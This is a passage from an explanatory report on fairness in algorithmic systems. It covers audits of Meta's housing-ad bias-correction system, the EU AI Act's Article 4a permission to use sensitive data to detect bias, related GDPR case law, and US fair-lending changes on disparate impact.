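In all 18 pairs that tested race, the mismatch was above 10 points without the system and below 10 with it, including 15 pairs where it fell below 5. For sex, the mismatch was below 5 points even without the system in 15 of 18 pairs, so the system had less to correct. The researchers calculated these mismatches against an estimate of the eligible audience, which they took from the average results of the advertisements that had the system on. This method is somewhat circular and could make the system look better than it is, but the estimate, 42% Black and 58% white, was close to the make-up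 of the accounts that Meta had matched to the lists.

Meta says it also applies the system to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement doesn't cover. Its effect on them was much weaker. The hair-product advertisement went to Black users 60–65% of the time with no label, 43–44% with a housing label and 55–60% with a job or credit label.

Across the 36 pairs, advertisements run with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. In four of the six hair-product tests, both of the groups compared saw less of the advertisement. This may be partly because the system lowers a bid unless both controllers vote to raise it.

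Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method, splitting the $20 equally among four separate campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did for the same money. However, the method requires knowing each person's race and gender, which the researchers had from voter records. They suggest that Meta could use its own estimates, but Meta would then have to act on each user's estimated race, which its present design avoids.

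### Disagreements over the target and the evidence

Several criticisms concern what the settlement counts as fair. An advertisement that a hundred men see once each and one woman sees a hundred times has no mismatch by sex, because the measure counts impressions, not people. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, written for the advocacy group Upturn and based on the same study, Ebadolahi (2025) argues that the number of different people reached matters far more. She also objects that the system covers only race and sex and ignores combinations of the two, so an advertisement shown only to Black men and white women could pass both tests. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) had earlier found discrimination in education advertising, which the system doesn't cover either.

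Coverage also counts every advertisement equally, however many impressions it receives. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the 19% with the most impressions received 79% of the total. Meta could therefore reach 81% coverage while leaving most impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues describe this as a loophole but don't claim that Meta used it, and the compliance figures give some reason to doubt that it did. In every period, coverage was higher for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions than for the set that also included smaller ones. But these figures can't show the coverage for advertisements with a million impressions.

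Meta had explained the design in 2023, writing that researchers and industry had not agreed on what fairness means in personalised advertising and that it could not wait for them to do so. Timmaraju and colleagues defend the eligible audience as a baseline because Meta already restricts how housing advertisers can target people, and its ranking algorithms don't affect who is eligible. This is a reasonable defence of who is in the audience, but a weaker one of how much each person counts, which depends on how many advertisements Meta has recently shown them. Ebadolahi wants a baseline that doesn't depend on past delivery.

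The race estimates are another weakness. Someone named Johnson in a ZIP code with a typical racial mix counts as white, because most Johnsons are. If Meta shows a housing advertisement to more Black people named Johnson in such places, it counts them as additional white viewers. The controller could then reduce the estimated mismatch while making the true one worse. Guidehouse considers the 50% threshold standard practice. In the artificial data for the March 2024 report, coverage was 1.4 to 2.6 points higher with a threshold of 60% and no noise than with Meta's method, so Meta doesn't seem to have chosen the more flattering option. But this test compared two sets of estimates, so it couldn't show how well either matched people's actual race.

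Outsiders can do little to settle such questions. Meta proposed and pays the reviewer, Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse receives no data on costs and has no direct access to Meta's internal records. Imana and colleagues add that Meta can blame the privacy noise if an outsider's results differ from its own, and they want future settlements to require proof that a company has applied the noise correctly. Their concern is justified for a single small advertisement, whose measured mismatch can vary by 11 points, but much less so for coverage, because errors in thousands of advertisements largely cancel. Over the 30 runs in October 2024, coverage at the 10-point limit stayed between 78.4% and 78.8%, so noise couldn't explain a large discrepancy in coverage.

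The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. The department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by the reviewer, the latest covering May to August 2024. It is unclear whether the court extended its oversight beyond June 2026, and whether Meta still runs the system or holds it to the same targets.

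## The European Union's permission to use sensitive data against bias

In the European Union, a lender needs a special legal basis even to record its customers' ethnic origin. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans the processing of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. Lawyers call these "special categories" of data. Sex and age are not among them, so a firm that wants to treat men and women equally needs only an ordinary legal basis to record their sex.

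One exception to the ban is explicit consent. But van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, writes that firms often can't obtain valid consent because they have so much more power than the person they ask. For example, an applicant may fear that saying no will cost her the loan. Another exception covers matters of substantial public interest, if an EU or national law authorises the processing and includes safeguards. Van Bekkum knew of no such national law in Europe for correcting biased AI. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 filled this gap.

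### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

Article 10(5) would have let providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted it on 27 July 2026 and added a broader permission, Article 4a.

A provider develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses one. The AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so a lender that trains its own scoring model is both a provider and a deployer. A lender that buys a model is only a deployer, so Article 10(5) gave it no permission to use sensitive data. Article 4a covers both lenders, as well as providers and deployers of AI that isn't high-risk. Van Bekkum describes a Dutch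 dating app, Breeze, which the national human rights institute told to correct its algorithm. Article 10(5) would not have helped Breeze, because dating apps aren't on the high-risk list, but Article 4a can help.

The European Commission had also proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary". The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the strict necessity standard. The legislators restored it, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

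Article 4a belongs to a chapter of the AI Act that already applied, so firms could probably use it from 27 July 2026. A recital, which explains the law but isn't binding like an article, ties the start to the Act's own "date of entry into application", which could mean 2 August 2026. Either way, the permission is available now. The duty to look for bias starts later, on 2 December 2027 for providers of credit scoring and the other high-risk uses on the Act's list, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The European Union made the permission available first so that providers could prepare. Deployers and providers of other AI systems may also use the permission, but Article 4a doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

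The permission may not cover every scoring method. Van Bekkum thinks the AI Act's definition of AI excludes most systems that follow hand-written rules, though this depends on context. A lender with a hand-written scorecard might therefore be unable to use Article 4a, even if the scorecard discriminates.

It is also unclear how far a high-risk provider may use sensitive data to correct a model. The provider's permission refers to the duty to examine training, validation and testing data for bias. Van Bekkum infers that a provider may not use sensitive data to look for bias encoded in the model itself. That could exclude the fair-training algorithms described earlier, which leave the data unchanged and adjust the model's errors. But the duty also includes "appropriate measures" to prevent and mitigate bias, which could cover training a fairer model. The permission for deployers doesn't mention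 data sets, so a lender that uses its own model might also rely on that permission.

### The conditions, applied to a private and fair model

A European lender that wants to train a fair model with attribute-level differential privacy must first show that using ethnicity data is strictly necessary. Van Bekkum infers from the case law of the EU's Court of Justice that the lender must define precisely which bias it is looking for and choose the least intrusive method that works. It should use a sample of customers if that is enough.

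Differential privacy complicates this because noise distorts results less in larger samples. The lender may have to explain why collecting more people's ethnicity and adding more noise is less intrusive than collecting fewer people's and adding less.

Article 4a then sets six conditions, which the lender must meet together.

Condition (a) is that other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", can't work effectively. Article 4a doesn't explicitly require the lender to try synthetic data first, but the lender must record why other data wouldn't work, which is hard to justify without evidence. Published tests may help. Zaccour and colleagues found that synthetic data could hide unequal treatment, and FLIP by design weakens the differences that an auditor needs to measure. Making realistic synthetic data also requires processing real sensitive data, so van Bekkum thinks a firm may need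 the permission for that step too.

Anonymised counts are a more serious obstacle for the lender. If a statistics office lawfully holds the ethnicity data and can supply noisy counts that are accurate enough to measure the gap, the lender may not need its own ethnicity data to detect bias, though it might still need such data to train a fairer model.

Under condition (b), the lender must limit re-use of the data and apply "state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures, including pseudonymisation". Differential privacy fits the ordinary meaning of that phrase, and "including" leaves the list open, though Article 4a doesn't mention differential privacy by name. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, named it as an example of a privacy-preserving technique in its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. Differential privacy is unlikely to be enough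 alone, because it limits what the trained model reveals but doesn't secure the stored ethnicity column. Article 4a sets no maximum ε, so even a very weak guarantee might qualify.

Condition (c) requires strict, documented access controls, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.

Condition (d) forbids the lender to send the data to other parties or give them access. A lender that collected ethnicity data and passed them to an outside auditor would appear to break this rule. The arrangement in which a regulator holds the data and the lender receives only private results fits better. Van Bekkum thinks a provider may receive anonymised data from a body that collected them lawfully, and suggests that a trusted third party could be an extra safeguard. Those are inferences, since condition (d) covers only data that leave the provider. The outside body also needs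 its own legal basis for holding the data.

In the secret-sharing system of Kilbertus and colleagues, each party holds numbers that look random alone but reveal ethnicity when combined. A recital of the AI Act supports technology that trains AI without passing raw data between parties, but it doesn't settle the harder question of whether one of these numbers counts as sensitive data.

Condition (e) requires the lender to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This suits a method that uses ethnicity only in training, but is hard to reconcile with the post-processing algorithm, which needs each new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the lender uses the model. Deletion also doesn't undo the privacy loss from models the lender has already trained.

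Finally, condition (f) requires the lender to record why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data could not achieve the same goal.

The lender must also have an ordinary legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. For the original exception, van Bekkum considered a legal obligation the most plausible basis, because the AI Act requires high-risk providers to examine their data for bias. That argument is now weaker, because the duty doesn't apply to credit scoring until December 2027 and Article 4a creates no such duty for deployers. Firms without such a duty may have to rely on their "legitimate interests" instead, which gives customers a right to object. If many customers object, the remaining sample may no longer be representative.

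### Whether the finished model is personal data

If the finished model itself contains customers' ethnicity data, conditions (d) and (e) could prevent the lender from selling the model and eventually require the lender to delete it. The lender therefore has a strong reason to show that the model is anonymous.

In Opinion 28/2024, the Board wrote that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so regulators have to decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting data about the people in the training set must be insignificant, and so must the chance of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators should consider all the means that the firm or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board lists resistance to membership inference and attribute inference among the relevant evidence. Its opinion guides regulators but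 doesn't bind the courts.

Attribute-level differential privacy addresses only part of this test. A small ε is a good argument that the model reveals little about a customer's ethnicity entry, but the guarantee doesn't cover her income, her repayment history or the fact that she is in the data. To argue that the whole model is anonymous, the lender would need protection for whole records or convincing results from running real attacks against the model.

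The Board's test is also difficult to apply to population patterns. In Jayaraman and Evans's experiment, an attack on a private model picked out Hispanic patients almost as accurately outside the training data as within it. A regulator who compares the two groups would conclude that the patients' own records contributed almost nothing to the attack's accuracy, while one who considers only the people in the training data might conclude that the model discloses their ethnicity. Comparing the groups seems better, since otherwise a model could count as personal data about people whose records had no effect on it.

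### When a surname becomes ethnicity data

The Court of Justice has ruled that ordinary data can fall under Article 9 if someone can deduce a sensitive attribute from them. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. The Court held that publishing these names counted as processing special categories of data, because a partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation.

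Two later rulings extended this approach. In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), the Court held that the ban can apply even if the revealed information is incorrect and the company did not want it. In 2024 (C-21/23), it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though a customer might be buying for someone else.

None of these rulings sets a minimum probability, and lawyers disagree about where the limit lies. Even a postcode can change the estimate of someone's ethnicity, as it did for Ruth. If any statistical link were enough to make data sensitive, every lender that stores addresses would be processing ethnicity data, and Article 9 would cover almost every customer file. A narrower reading would consider how strongly the data point to an attribute and what the firm does with them. That seems more workable, although the Meta ruling makes it risky for a firm to rely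 only on the defence that it never meant to infer anything.

A lender that deliberately converts surnames and postcodes into ethnicity estimates has a much weaker case for avoiding the ban. If it used BISG to measure bias in Europe, as LinkedIn does in the United States, it would probably need Article 4a, just as it would if it asked customers directly. Van Bekkum lists proxy methods among those that can reduce the need for sensitive data, but after C-184/20 the estimates may themselves be sensitive data.

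Neither differential privacy nor equal approval rates can remove this problem, because the lender still has the surnames and addresses.

The GDPR itself may change. *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus* (Rudl, 2026) reports that EU governments agreed in October 2026 on their position on a separate package of amendments, which would make it easier to train AI on personal data. The governments still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

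### What American lenders may ask

US lending law restricts asking about race, but it has no equivalent to Article 9's general ban on processing such data. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), generally forbids creditors to ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. It also forbids them to consider these characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless the law permits or requires it.

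There are several exceptions. Mortgage lenders must ask about race so that the government can monitor discrimination. Any lender may ask as part of a "self-test" of its compliance with ECOA, if it explains the purpose and tells applicants that they needn't answer. A 2010 law also requires lenders to ask small businesses about the race, sex and ethnicity of their main owners. Where feasible, lenders must keep the answers from the staff who decide on the loan. The CFPB revised the rules for collecting these data in 2026, and lenders have until 1 January 2028 to comply.

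The exception for special purpose credit programmes has also become much narrower. These programmes could reserve loans for a disadvantaged group, and a lender could ask applicants whether they belonged to it. Under the April 2026 rule summarised in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, programmes run by for-profit organisations may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who is eligible.

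For other loans, US lenders and regulators have long estimated race from surnames and addresses to check for discrimination. Estimating race this way may itself need a special legal basis in the EU, while the larger uncertainty in the US is whether lenders still have a legal reason to do it.

### The dispute over unequal effects

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate liability for "disparate impact", another name for the effects test, as far as possible. The CFPB proposed removing the test from Regulation B that November and adopted the change in April 2026. It took effect six days before the EU widened its permission to use sensitive data to look for bias.

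ECOA makes it unlawful to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that this covers unequal treatment but not unequal results. It contrasts ECOA with the laws on employment and housing, where the Supreme Court found wording about the effects of an action. Opponents reply that Congress did intend to cover effects, and a Senate report on the 1976 act is good evidence for their view. It explained that courts could look at "the effects of a creditor's practices" as well as motives, and cited the leading employment case as a guide. The CFPB acknowledges this history but gives more weight to the statute's wording.

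The Supreme Court has not decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. It ruled in 2024 that courts, not agencies, have the final say on what a statute means, so the CFPB's reading may not last. Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development organisations had sued on 29 October 2026 to overturn the changes. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second lawsuit against the rule.

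The CFPB worries that liability for unequal results leads creditors to consider race when they design their policies, and a fair-training algorithm does consider race, even if the finished model never receives it. Supporters of fair training can argue that every applicant still faces the same model, but a lender can't safely assume that a court would accept this, especially if the lender no longer has to prevent unequal results. Some commenters asked the CFPB to clarify whether creditors could still lawfully use proxy analysis just to check their own compliance.

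Deliberate discrimination remains illegal, including through a proxy, so a lender that rejected applicants from postcode 1 to avoid group A would still break the law. If the lender rejected them because of past defaults there, Ruth could still be turned down, but under the CFPB's reading she would have no claim under ECOA. She might still have a claim under the Fair Housing Act if she had applied for a mortgage, or under state law if she had applied for a car loan.
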